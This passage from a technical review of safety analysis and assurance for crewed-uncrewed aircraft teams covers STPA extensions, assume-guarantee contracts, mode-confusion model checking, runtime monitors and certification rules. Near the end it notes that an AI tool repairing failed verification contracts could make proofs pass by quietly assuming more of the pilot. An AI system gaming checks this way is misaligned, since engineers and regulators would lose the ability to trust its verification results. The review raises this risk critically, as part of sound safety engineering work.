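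The analyst then lists combinations of actions. With two controllers and two possible actions, each controller may or may not take each action, which gives 2⁴ or 16 combinations. The analyst asks in what circumstances each would be hazardous. Kopeikin designed this step to find four kinds of problem with authority, illustrated here with invented examples:

- Gaps: a pilot and a ground operator each leave it to the other to watch a drone's fuel.
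- Overlaps: both of them turn the drone's camera, in opposite directions.
- Transfers: the ground operator gives up control of the drone before the pilot has taken it.
- Mismatches: authority and responsibility are split, as between A and the pilot in the boat search.

Timing can also make a combination unsafe. Kopeikin and colleagues list eight orderings for two controllers and two actions, such as one controller starting an action before the other has finished. In the transfer example, both people take the correct action, but in the wrong order.

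With *n* controllers and *m* actions there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations, so three controllers with three actions have 512, while a pilot and eight drones with four actions have 2³⁶, or nearly 69 billion. Kopeikin's algorithm automates part of the listing and keeps the number manageable through abstraction, which means judging a whole group of combinations before looking at individual ones. For example, an analyst could first ask whether it is dangerous for no team member to steer a drone, or for more than one to do so. The analyst would then need to consider which members are involved only in the dangerous cases.

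The analyst first looks for causes within each controller, asking why it might have acted as it did. The analyst then checks each of the nine dynamics for problems between the controllers, and finally considers all other causes, such as commands that arrive late or aircraft that don't respond as expected.

Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a manned-unmanned aircraft team and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, and Kopeikin also invented the method. A stronger test would give two equally skilled teams the same amount of time, with one using STPA-Teaming and the other using an older method.

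Bishop also used the method, in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), to study how aircraft might lose a laser link. Each end of such a link must point accurately at the other, so two aircraft have to coordinate to keep it. Bishop found scenarios that involved poor coordination as well as ones that involved failed components. A team may therefore lose its link because of how its members fly, so an analyst shouldn't assume that every dropout is an equipment fault.

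### The lost-link example, from unsafe combination to design constraint

The hazard in the search is that A and B come within 500 metres of each other. The relevant controllers are A's computer and the pilot, and the actions are turning A onto its lost-link route and sending B north. Each controller can take or not take each action, which gives 16 combinations. A's computer can't command B, which rules out eight, and the pilot can't turn A without a link, which rules out four more. The table shows what happens in the remaining four if the pilot decides at second 20.

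| A's computer | Pilot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps A on its search route | Keeps B in reserve | Safe |
| Keeps A on its search route | Sends B north | Safe: the paths are 1,000 m apart |
| Turns A east | Keeps B in reserve | Safe: A passes about 800 m north of B |
| Turns A east | Sends B north | Hazardous from about second 29 to second 46 |

In the original example A turned before the pilot sent B, so the analyst next considers what happens if the pilot sends B first. If the pilot gave the command at second 5, A would turn five seconds later and the aircraft would pass within about 280 metres of each other. A display that drew A's lost-link route after ten seconds of silence would have prevented the command at second 20 but not this one. A rule that nobody enters the lost-link route until A has reported that it is elsewhere would not prevent this command either, because A's last report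 would be only five seconds old.

Even an order given two seconds before the link failed would bring the aircraft within 500 metres of each other. The pilot's picture would be completely accurate at that moment, so no test of the pilot's awareness could reveal the hazard, which comes from what A might do next.

The causes fall into three groups:

- Inside the controllers: A's computer turns because the link has been silent for ten seconds, and it takes no account of B. The pilot sends B because the display shows A flying north.
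- Between the controllers: the link breaks, A gains the authority to leave its route, the pilot's picture stops matching A's, and A and B have no way to arrange who gives way.
- Elsewhere: B receives its order late, or A carries an out-of-date lost-link route that differs from the one in the mission plan.

From each cause the analyst derives a design constraint, meaning something the system must or must not do.

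| Cause | Design constraint |
|---|---|
| The display presents A's last reported route as current | The display must mark the route as unconfirmed as soon as reports stop |
| The pilot checks B's path only against displayed routes | While A is silent, the control software must hold any order that would send B within 500 m of A's lost-link route |
| A's link fails when B is already on its way | By second 10, the software must check B's path again and tell the pilot if B has to turn away |
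| A turns after ten seconds, but the warning comes after 60 | Nobody may change either timer without reviewing the other |
| A's stored route differs from the mission plan | The software must compare the two before take-off |

These constraints are specific enough to test. Under the third, B has already set off when the link fails, and the aircraft would not come within 500 metres of each other before second 22. A warning at second 10 therefore leaves at least 12 seconds for the pilot to react and for B to turn. Testers can use a simulator to check whether that is enough.

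A stricter design would keep B clear of A's possible lost-link routes even when the link is working. Safety would then not rely on the pilot's reactions, but because A could lose its link anywhere along its search route, B might have to stay out of most of the area to the east. The analysis identifies this tradeoff but doesn't determine which design to use.

The constraints can also create hazards. If the software holds back an order to B, the pilot might be unable to move B out of the way of another aircraft. An override would solve that problem, but it would let the pilot send B into A's path again. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis after every design change.

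### STPA-Coordination and the Valkyrie drones

A second extension of STPA focuses on how decision-makers coordinate. Kip Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) introduced STPA-Coordination, in which analysts look for causes using four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements that coordination depends on. The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

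Communication is only one of the nine. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024) stress in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* that it isn't the same as coordination. Even if A and B could exchange messages, they would still need a rule about which of them should turn.

Kip Johnson compared the method with an official hazard analysis of how drones could share airspace with other military and civil flights, and found additional scenarios and recommendations. He also used a companion method to investigate a 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shooting, and reports that it had advantages over the official investigations in identifying influences on the accident. The drone comparison is better evidence that the method can find hazards in advance, because anyone investigating an accident already knows how it ended.

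*A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (Pennington, 2024) applied STPA-Coordination to a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that fights alongside a crewed one. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presented the method in a safety journal. *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) used the method to derive 139 design constraints for an autonomous space system. These projects show that engineers can use the method on realistic designs, but they provide little independent evidence because Kip Johnson supervised or co-wrote all of them.

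*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian study by a different group, applies STPA-Coordination to a course that certifies operators of Valkyrie, a military drone swarm. The five-day course consists of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees manage up to three drones and alternate between mission operator, who assigns tasks and watches what the drones find, and vehicle operator, who handles launches, landings and batteries.

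The researchers collected voice recordings, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. Their analysis concentrates on two sessions flown on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud. They followed the syllabus and the operating guidelines in both, but the researchers still found three main kinds of coordination problem:

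- Authority: trainees sometimes couldn't tell whether a message from a colleague was an order or a suggestion, particularly when they were swapping roles. This delayed tasks.
- Communication: with several drones flying, alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed the trainees, who missed cues or responded late.
- Predictability and common understanding: trainees were unsure which sensor a drone would give priority to, and whether it would carry on with a task.

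The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a drone lost its link or ran low on battery, but the uncertainty about what the drones would do was still a problem. Stensrud and colleagues propose that the interface show each task's status and who has authority to give orders, that alerts be filtered by priority, and that training include opponents who change their behaviour.

These proposals are sensible, but two sessions can't show how common the problems are or whether the changes would fix them. A problem that arises in one session in ten has an 81% chance of appearing in neither of two sessions. The paper doesn't report how many operators took part, and it compares STPA-Coordination with no other method. It therefore goes beyond its evidence when it concludes that the resulting constraints and training directly improved coordination, and when it claims that less structured methods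 couldn't have been as complete. The researchers chose the method because observers had already noticed coordination problems, so it is hard to tell how much the analysis added to the observers' notes.

### Pairing the person's decisions with the machine's

STPA begins with commands and feedback, while *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) follows the decisions of a person and a machine side by side. It describes each as repeating a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The loops may run at very different speeds. The analyst draws both on one diagram, marks every point where information passes from one loop to the other, and asks how each exchange could go wrong.

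One set of questions is about the person's intent: whether they are using the machine's output as the designer meant, misusing it, abusing it, or no longer using it, which the researchers call disuse. The other set is about the machine's behaviour. The table's examples are invented and describe software that recommends the order in which aircraft should land.

| Property | Question | Example of a problem |
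|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | One recommendation in 20 is unworkable |
| Bias | Do unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? | Most of the unworkable ones involve small aircraft |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Identical traffic produces different landing orders |
| Stability | Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A ten-second delay reshuffles the whole order |
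| Uncertainty | Does the system allow for doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | It treats a rough fuel estimate as exact |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | Its recommendations become useless in heavy snow |

Larwood and colleagues work through a similar air-traffic example. A December 2023 incident inspired it, in which an aircraft with a fuel emergency missed a chance to land earlier because its controller had a complex and heavy workload. In their imagined system, an aircraft asks for an unplanned landing. The controller and the software each work out where it should fit into the sequence, and the controller can accept the software's recommendation or use their own plan.

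Suppose the controller can't understand the software's recommendation. The analysts trace the problem back to two possible causes: unusual data near the limits of what the software can handle, and a recommendation that keeps changing in response to small changes in the traffic. They then trace the problem's effects and find that the controller might begin to ignore the software, or might follow it without understanding it.

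Different mitigations suit different points on this path. Designers could make the software ignore trivial changes in its input, or warn the controller when conditions approach the software's limits, although Larwood and colleagues acknowledge that those limits can be hard to detect. Managers could also watch for controllers who accept unusually many or few recommendations.

The air-traffic system is imaginary, so the example illustrates the method without testing it. None of the six machine questions covers whether a person can understand the output in time, even though the example depends on a person failing to do so. The researchers suggest adding more questions, including some about time.

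A more serious limitation for a team of aircraft is that the analyst examines only the exchanges shown on the diagram. In the boat search, the method would probably expose the outdated route on the pilot's display. But A and B never exchange anything, so the diagram would have no line between them and an analyst could overlook the conflict between their paths. Paired loops seem best suited to one person working with one adviser, while STPA-Teaming better suits teams in which several members can move things into each other's way.

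### Analysts, probabilities and completeness

All these methods depend heavily on the people using them. In the wingman project, building the model took 54 hours, and Pennington and colleagues noted that the later steps needed more creativity and knowledge of the system. *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023) reported that practical guidance was hard to find and proposed a more systematic way to do some of the steps. Two teams of analysts could easily draw different control structures for the same aircraft and then find different hazards. The number of scenarios is also a poor measure of quality, because one analyst may use three scenarios to cover what another covers in one.

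Defenders of STPA can point to a blind comparison from 2022, which MIT lists. Two expert teams examined a real industrial system whose flaws had already led to a costly incident, but neither team knew about the flaws. One used STPA and the other used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a standard method in the process industries. The STPA team made critical recommendations that the HAZOP team missed and that would have prevented the incident. This is better evidence than an inventor's own case study, but with only one team per method, the STPA team may have just been more skilled. John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, also co-wrote the study.

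MIT's list also includes a 2021 report on training staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After seminars and workshops, the staff used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This suggests that newcomers can learn the method, but not that they would all find the same flaws. A team could check how far its results depend on its analysts by having two groups work separately and comparing their lists.

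STPA doesn't produce probabilities, so it can show that the pilot might send B into A's path, but not how often. Designers with 83 design considerations and a limited budget need some way to choose among them. Neogi and colleagues also describe US limits on how often equipment may enter dangerous states, and a list of scenarios can't show that a design meets them.

Defenders of STPA usually reply that the probabilities in other methods are often guesses, especially for software and human decisions. In *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk* (2021), Gregorian and Yoo propose ranking STPA's findings by how effective the available mitigations are, instead of by estimated likelihood. By that standard, software that holds back a dangerous order would rank above a note in the pilot's manual. Designers can use this ranking to compare fixes, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

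The two kinds of analysis can work together. STPA identified the combination of a lost link and an order to B. A team could then use flight records to measure how often links fail for more than ten seconds and how often pilots send a second aircraft during a dropout, and replace the invented estimate of one mission in 2,000 with a measured one. The staff at the nuclear regulator also regarded STPA as a complement to their existing work.

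No analyst can show that a list of hazards is complete. The 16 combinations in the search are complete for two controllers and two actions, but the analyst chose which controllers and actions to include. If a coastguard helicopter joined the search, none of the 16 would include it. Leveson says that STPA can reveal "unknown unknowns" early in development. It can reveal hazards that designers hadn't considered, but only those involving things that somebody put in the model.

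More detail tends to reveal more hazards. In *Model-Based Approach to Support Safety Driven Design and Satisfy MIL-STD-882E Requirements* (Shea, 2025), STPA-Coordination produced 41 design considerations for a small drone at its preliminary design review and 78 at the critical review that followed. Some of the increase may reflect a design with more parts to analyse, but a team that stopped after the first review would still have missed some of the later findings.

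This objection is a reason to write down what the model leaves out, but not to prefer fault trees or failure modes analysis, which can't show completeness either. For the boat search, the analyst could record the assumptions that no other aircraft will enter the area, that B's link will keep working while A's is down, and that both aircraft will fly at 40 metres per second. The crew can check the first before take-off, and software can monitor the other two throughout the flight.

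## Proving properties of the team and monitoring them in operation

One design constraint for the boat search requires the software to hold back dangerous orders to B while A is silent. Testers could test this constraint a thousand times in a simulator and still miss the one sequence of events that violates it. Formal verification uses mathematics to check every sequence that a model of the system allows. A common tool is a model checker, a program that explores all the states the model can reach. If a property fails, the program prints a counterexample, a list of the steps that lead to the failure.

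### Contracts for people and machines

A model of a whole team can be too large to explore, since even ten components with ten states each have ten billion possible combinations of states. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the problem by giving each component a contract, which states what the component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. A tool checks that the guarantees satisfy the assumptions components make about each other, and together imply the property wanted of the whole system. Engineers check separately that each component meets its contract.

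Contracts can make analysis much faster. In Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), analysing a drug infusion pump's controller as a single model took over an hour and proved 12 of 19 properties, while the analysis with contracts took 4 minutes 33 seconds.

A person can have a contract too. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) gives contracts for a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot, and the ones below are simplified versions. The aircraft has three position sensors: GPS, a laser scanner (lidar) and an inertial unit, which calculates position from the aircraft's own motion. A sensor counts as unreliable if the position it reports is too far from those reported by both others. Time passes in steps.

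| Member | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Nothing | Each reports a position at every step, which may be wrong |
| Co-pilot | The pilot answers each alert at the next step | It alerts the pilot to an unreliable sensor and recommends a reliable one if there is one. It changes sensor only if the pilot agrees, and only to the one it recommended |
| Pilot | Each alert names the sensor | The pilot answers "agree" or "disagree" at the step after each alert |

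The team's property is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

To see why the contracts imply this, suppose the aircraft is using GPS, and that one step ago GPS was already unreliable and another sensor was reliable. The co-pilot recommends only reliable sensors, so it can't have just switched to GPS. So GPS was already in use, and the co-pilot had sent an alert and recommended an alternative. The pilot must now have answered, and must have disagreed, because the co-pilot would have switched sensors if the pilot had agreed.

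The proof shows that the team respects the pilot's authority, but it does not guarantee that the aircraft's position estimate is correct. Two sensors with the same error would both count as reliable and outvote a correct third one. A pilot who wrongly rejects every alert can also keep a bad sensor in use indefinitely without violating the property.

### What the Collins Aerospace framework proved

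Collins Aerospace and its partners developed these contracts for NASA as part of a larger framework. Davis, in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, describes its main parts:

- An architecture model, written in a language called AADL, shows the pilot, the co-pilot and the connections between them.
- A tool called AGREE checks the contracts.
- A tool called AMASE injects faults, such as a pilot who answers late, and checks which properties still hold.
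- A translator converts the co-pilot's software into a form that the model checker nuXmv can analyse. The software consists of rules written in Soar, a framework for modelling human thinking.

The researchers tried the framework in two scenarios with a simulated AW609, an aircraft with tilting rotors. In one, tall buildings disrupt GPS and the co-pilot alerts the pilot. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot aborts the landing, the co-pilot proposes other sites, and the pilot chooses one.

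Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine team properties that they proved with AGREE, all about sensors. One is that the sensor in use doesn't change if the pilot disagrees with an alert. They also ran nuXmv queries on the co-pilot's software, 24 for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. The queries checked, for example, whether the throttle stayed within its limit and whether the co-pilot marked a sensor as unreliable once its error was too large. The evidence for the aborted landing is therefore mainly about the co-pilot rather than the team.

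The work exposed nine errors: five in the co-pilot's design, two in the translation, one in the co-pilot's requirements and one in the pilot's contract. In the most instructive one, the co-pilot's software didn't check whether a sensor was reliable before recommending a switch to it. The contract required this check and the team proof above depends on it, so the proof, though valid, didn't apply to the software as written.

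In another error, the translation gave a variable the wrong type, so nuXmv "proved" properties that should have failed. A sensible precaution is to include some properties known to be false and check that the tool rejects them.

The two sets of proofs are also only loosely linked. The researchers developed the architecture model and the software in parallel, and the software did not represent a "recommended sensor", so nuXmv could check only the nearest equivalent of some contracts. Even so, the framework partly closes the gap that CRUSER sees between whole-system properties and verifiable requirements.

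### A silent pilot and a co-pilot that learns

The 2021 proofs assumed that the pilot always answered. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used AMASE to model a pilot who does not always answer, and two team requirements failed. One was that the pilot would answer. The other was the property about unreliable sensors, for which AMASE found a two-step counterexample: the co-pilot recommends a reliable sensor, the pilot does not respond, and the aircraft keeps using the unreliable one.

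In the extended design, the co-pilot switches sensors by itself after five seconds of silence if the error is in the range classed as safety-critical. But the errors in the counterexample were in two lower ranges, so this rule, as described, wouldn't prevent it. The researchers demonstrated automatic switching in simulation but didn't report a proof that the rule restores the failed property. The rule also shifts some authority to the machine, which can switch sensors without explicit consent.

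The new co-pilot also learns when the pilot wants an alert. It always gives one for safety-critical errors and never for normal ones. In the two ranges between them, it learns from a reward for each alert the pilot accepts and a penalty for each one the pilot rejects.

Neogi and colleagues report the scores that the co-pilot gave its rules over 50 learning trials. After about 35 trials, the score for giving an alert settled near 1.70 and the score for withholding one near −1.60. The result depended on the starting values, so two copies of the same co-pilot could learn to warn at different levels of error. Neogi and colleagues call deciding when to stop training "more an art than a science".

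A script simulated the pilot in these trials. One of its programmed preferences was for notifications about small GPS errors but not larger ones, which few real pilots would want. The trials therefore tested whether the software could learn a preference, but not whether it would learn a useful one from a person.

Davis reports that the team proved every requirement again after adding the learning function. However, Ganeriwala and colleagues say their architecture model doesn't represent the learning algorithm. The contracts fix what happens for normal and safety-critical errors, whatever the co-pilot learns about the errors in between. This is a good way to limit a learning system, but a pilot who carelessly dismisses useful alerts about those intermediate errors could still teach the co-pilot to stop giving them.

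### Finding mode confusion

An automated system can behave very differently in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, looks for it by modeling both the machine and what the operator believes about the machine. A model checker runs the two models side by side through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they differ.

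Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulators. A crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain armed the autopilot's altitude capture, which should stop a climb at the chosen height.

| Event | What the autopilot will do | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot arms the capture | Stop at 5,000 feet | Stop at 5,000 feet |
| The aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Level off, in a new mode that disarms the capture | Stop at 5,000 feet |
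| The pilot adjusts the climb rate | Leave the new mode and keep climbing | Stop at 5,000 feet |

In the simulator, the captain adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second after the autopilot changed mode, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but it had armed and then disarmed itself. Rushby's tool found the same sequence in 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer.

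It also found that, with a proposed repair in place, selecting "altitude hold" would cancel the capture without the pilot expecting it. Once Rushby had fixed that, the tool found that pressing the capture button a second time could also mislead the pilot. After one more change, the two models agreed.

Rushby then added a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed. If a light showed the capture's true state and the pilot checked the light before every action, the tool found no surprises following the pilot's actions. Designers can use this kind of analysis to test a display before anyone builds it.

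Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, say that extracting an accurate mental model from a person remains difficult. Rushby avoids this problem by using a plausible model, based for instance on training materials. A mismatch with that model is a useful warning, but finding no mismatch gives little assurance about a pilot who understands the system differently.

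Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, found 52 state changes that a driving system's interface didn't communicate clearly. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with simulation, which can represent the behaviour of pilots and aircraft in more detail.

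In the boat search, A would turn east after ten seconds without a link according to the machine's model, but keep to the displayed route according to the pilot's. A model checker would need only two events to show this difference, the link failing and ten seconds passing.

### Checking statements about who knows what

Formal tools can also use the logic of group knowledge to check, for example, whether the pilot always knows A's route before sending B north. Wang and Pinto found very little work of this kind on human operators. Few tools support it, and the usual logics idealise how people reason.

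The survey describes one model-checking study, of the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. It reproduced the conclusion that, just before the crash, the pilots believed none of the signals on their displays. Ahrenbach (2018), in *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer*, analysed an earlier moment in the same flight with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof. The airspeed readings had become inconsistent, probably because ice had blocked a sensor, and the flight computers had switched to a mode without some of the usual protection against stalling. The pilot then pulled the nose up hard. Ahrenbach reasons as follows:

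1. Pilots act only if they believe the action is safe, so this pilot believed it was.
2. The action wasn't safe. Only true things count as known, so the pilot didn't know it was safe.
3. Someone who believes a thing also believes that they know it.
4. The pilot therefore didn't know that he didn't know.

If *s* means "pulling up is safe" and ¬ means "not", the conclusion is ¬*Ks* and ¬*K*¬*Ks*. Ahrenbach proposes a monitor that would make this inference in flight and dim less important displays, so that the pilot notices the missing information. The first assumption is the weak point, because a startled pilot may pull back on the controls without forming any belief about safety, or may know that an action is dangerous but judge the alternative to be worse.

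Both analyses concern an airline crew with conventional automation. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) uses an operator's knowledge to evaluate another conventional machine, the Therac-25 radiation therapy system. Checking knowledge in this way is still mostly a proposal for teams with autonomous members.

### Runtime assurance

Some software is too complex to verify before use, especially if it learns from data. Runtime assurance lets such software operate under supervision. In the standard design, called Simplex, a monitor watches the complex controller and hands control to a simpler, verified one if the system approaches an unsafe state. *GURU* (2026) traces the design to a 2001 paper and notes its later use in flight control and spacecraft. The backup doesn't have to do the whole job, so a search drone's backup might only need to make it climb and circle.

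The monitor must act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose a drone flies straight at the edge of its permitted area at 40 metres per second. If it banks at 30 degrees, it needs about 285 metres to turn parallel to the edge. If handing over to the backup takes one second, the monitor must act at least 325 metres from the edge. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes monitors that calculate during operation which states the system could reach next, and use the result to decide when to switch to the backup.

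A cautious monitor may take over when nothing is wrong. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that Simplex lets the complex controller operate only in states from which engineers can certify that the backup will recover. They therefore use several backups and choose among them according to the conditions. Their design for mobile robots remained safe when they injected faults. Safety filters, another approach, continually correct the controller's commands, but they can cause "chattering", or rapid switching back and forth.

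Militaries are interested in runtime assurance for crewed-uncrewed teams. AFRC News' *US, Japan formalize SAMURAI project arrangement to advance AI safety* reports that the US and Japan agreed to develop runtime assurance for uncrewed aircraft that use AI. They intend the results to inform how these aircraft will operate with next-generation fighters.

### A monitor for the whole team

In the boat search, A's lost-link route worked much like a Simplex backup, but it was safe only for A alone. So designers have to verify a backup against what the other team members might be doing. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex in which every agent has its own monitor, and says that reasoning about how the agents interact makes the problem substantially harder.

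A team-level monitor could detect disagreement between members. In this invented design, it runs in the pilot's aircraft, because A may be out of contact, and holds a copy of A's lost-link rules. Every second it compares the route A should now be following with the route on the pilot's display. It sounds an alarm if the two differ by more than 100 metres at any point in the next minute and this difference persists for three seconds.

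A turns at second 10, so the alarm sounds at second 13, seven seconds before the pilot would have sent B north. If B were already on its way, at least nine seconds would remain before the aircraft came too close. A keeps to its search route during dropouts of less than ten seconds, so the monitor would stay silent then and avoid most needless warnings without the display's 60-second delay.

The monitor works only if A's behaviour is predictable. A drone that chooses its own manoeuvres, like the Air Force's new ones, might have no stored route to copy. The monitor would then have to allow for everywhere the drone could have gone, which at 40 metres per second is a circle 800 metres in radius after 20 seconds, and it would sound many more false alarms. It would also compare A's plan with the display, not with what the pilot believes, so it couldn't detect whether the pilot had looked at the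 display.

Other monitors could check the team's orders. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A similar check could warn a pilot that an order would leave a drone without enough fuel to return.

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. If the contract includes the assumption that the pilot will answer within five seconds and the pilot doesn't, the proof no longer applies. The software could then switch to a mode that needs no answer, such as keeping B in reserve.

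### Testing the pilot's contract

Engineers can change a machine that breaks its contract, but they have much less control over a person. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge this by putting the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks. The interface can enforce some of them, such as by disabling the button for aborting a landing unless the aircraft is landing, but it can't make a pilot notice an alert.

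A contract can also require too much of people. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett, who led the cookie-delivery study, criticises designs that require people to supervise complex systems, detect subtle problems and take over instantly. A contract can include all of these requirements in one line, and a tool will accept it.

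The risk of assuming too much of the pilot grows as AI takes over more of the work. Collins Aerospace (2025) tested an assistant that repairs failed AGREE contracts, using 13 scenarios with faults in a car model. The assistant made every contract valid, with people supplying less than 0.1% of the input. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes that AI generate the system models, contracts and code, then start the verification. But one easy way to repair a failed proof is to assume more of the pilot, so a person should review every change to a human contract, even if the tool reports success.

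A better approach is to work out the least that the proof must assume about the pilot. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* does something similar for neural networks that interpret camera images, generating the assumptions about the network that the rest of the system needs to be safe. Pasareanu, in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, combines this kind of proof with monitoring during operation. For a pilot, engineers could calculate the slowest safe response. If the team monitor gives nine seconds' warning and B needs four to receive an order and turn clear, the pilot has five seconds to respond.

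Experiments can test that figure. Neogi and colleagues say specialists already recognise that crews don't always react as designers expect, and that crew reactions may need to be studied with real pilots in simulators. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two standards committees to address the issue, but the industry has no well-established guidance on how to validate assumptions about crew reactions.

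Suppose 60 pilots each face one unexpected alarm during a busy part of a simulated mission, and three take longer than five seconds to respond. This refutes the claim that pilots always respond in time and suggests that about 5% don't. If all 60 had responded in time, the true rate of late responses could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. Giving each pilot 20 alarms would produce more data, but pilots who expect an alarm will probably respond faster than they would in service.

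The experiment should also include false alarms and misleading recommendations. The co-pilot contract requires an answer but not a correct one, so a pilot who agrees with everything satisfies it. Testers need to measure both how quickly pilots answer and how often they are correct.

If the results refute a contract, engineers can give the pilot more time, have the software turn B away by itself, or prove the property again for a pilot who may not respond at all. The last option is the most informative, because it shows which protections depend on the pilot.

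## Building the assurance argument and getting approval

Proofs, simulator results and hazard lists each cover part of what a team does. Before the team can fly, someone with the power to refuse approval has to decide whether the combined evidence is sufficient. In civil aviation this is a regulator, and in defence it is usually an official in the organisation that wants the aircraft. Most of the rules they apply were written when pilots made nearly all the decisions.

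### Civil rules and the aircraft as a tool

A new type of civil aircraft needs a type certificate before it can enter service. In the United States, the applicant and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agree on which regulations apply, and the applicant then shows that the design meets them. Two sections of the rules for large aeroplanes are the most relevant to a human-machine team, and the rules for other aircraft contain similar sections.

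Section 25.1302 covers the equipment the crew uses. Controls and displays must be clear and show the crew the effects of their actions. The equipment must be "predictable and unambiguous" in its behavior and let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, it must also let a skilled crew manage errors that come from honest, foreseeable use.

Section 25.1309, which the FAA revised in 2024, requires designers to make dangerous failures rare and to ensure that the aircraft alerts the crew to them. For a failure that would probably destroy a large airliner, the usual target is no more than about one per billion flight hours.

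Engineers can show compliance with section 25.1309 by following two industry standards from 2023: ARP4754B, on developing aircraft systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety. Neogi and colleagues explain that analysts using ARP4761A consider how each aircraft function could fail, how they expect the crew to respond, and how the failure would affect the people on board. A separate human-factors team does the analysis behind the descriptions of crew response and effects on people.

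If the expected response is wrong, a failure can look much less serious than it is. After the 737 MAX accidents, two committees of SAE International, which publishes both standards, took up this problem. One specialises in development assurance and the other in human factors. A subcommittee has begun drafting reports on how the two professions should work together, and one of these, AIR7127, was in draft in 2024.

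Neogi and colleagues point out that all these requirements treat the aircraft as the pilot's tool. Designers must therefore make the equipment understandable to the pilot, but the two sections don't clearly require anyone to show that a machine gets what it needs from the pilot or from another machine. The assumption also affects the evidence designers need. They can often predict a crew's response from long experience with similar cockpits, but a new division of work has no such history, so they need fresh experiments.

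The original search team might well pass if an assessor applied the two sections to each of its parts separately. Aircraft A's turn was predictable, the display was easy to read, and losing the link triggered a planned response that restored contact. A careful assessor could object that drawing an out-of-date route as if it were current is ambiguous, so a broad reading of section 25.1302 can catch some team problems. But neither section requires anyone to compare A's ten-second timer with the display's 60-second timer.

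The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closer to regulating teams. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning divides human-AI teaming into two classes. In *cooperation*, the AI helps a person reach their goal under a division of tasks the designers fixed beforehand. In *collaboration*, the two work towards a shared goal, share situation awareness and can reassign tasks as they go. Collaboration sensibly requires more evidence, but the class doesn't indicate how dangerous the interactions are. A followed a stored route under a fixed division of tasks, so it would belong in the cooperation class at most.

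### Defence rules

MIL-STD-882E, the main US military standard for system safety, covers hazards in hardware and software from design to disposal (EverySpec, *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, 2012). If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only its definitions and general requirements are mandatory. One of the optional tasks is a hazard analysis for systems of systems, which is the most likely to reveal a conflict between A and B. A contractor could therefore comply with the standard without doing this analysis.

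CRUSER considers the standard inadequate for human-machine teams and says this matters because commanders will avoid even very capable machines if they remain responsible for what the machines do. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly complains that the standard offers a general method but little detail on how to reduce particular risks. It seems fairer to say that the standard permits an analysis of the whole team but doesn't ensure one.

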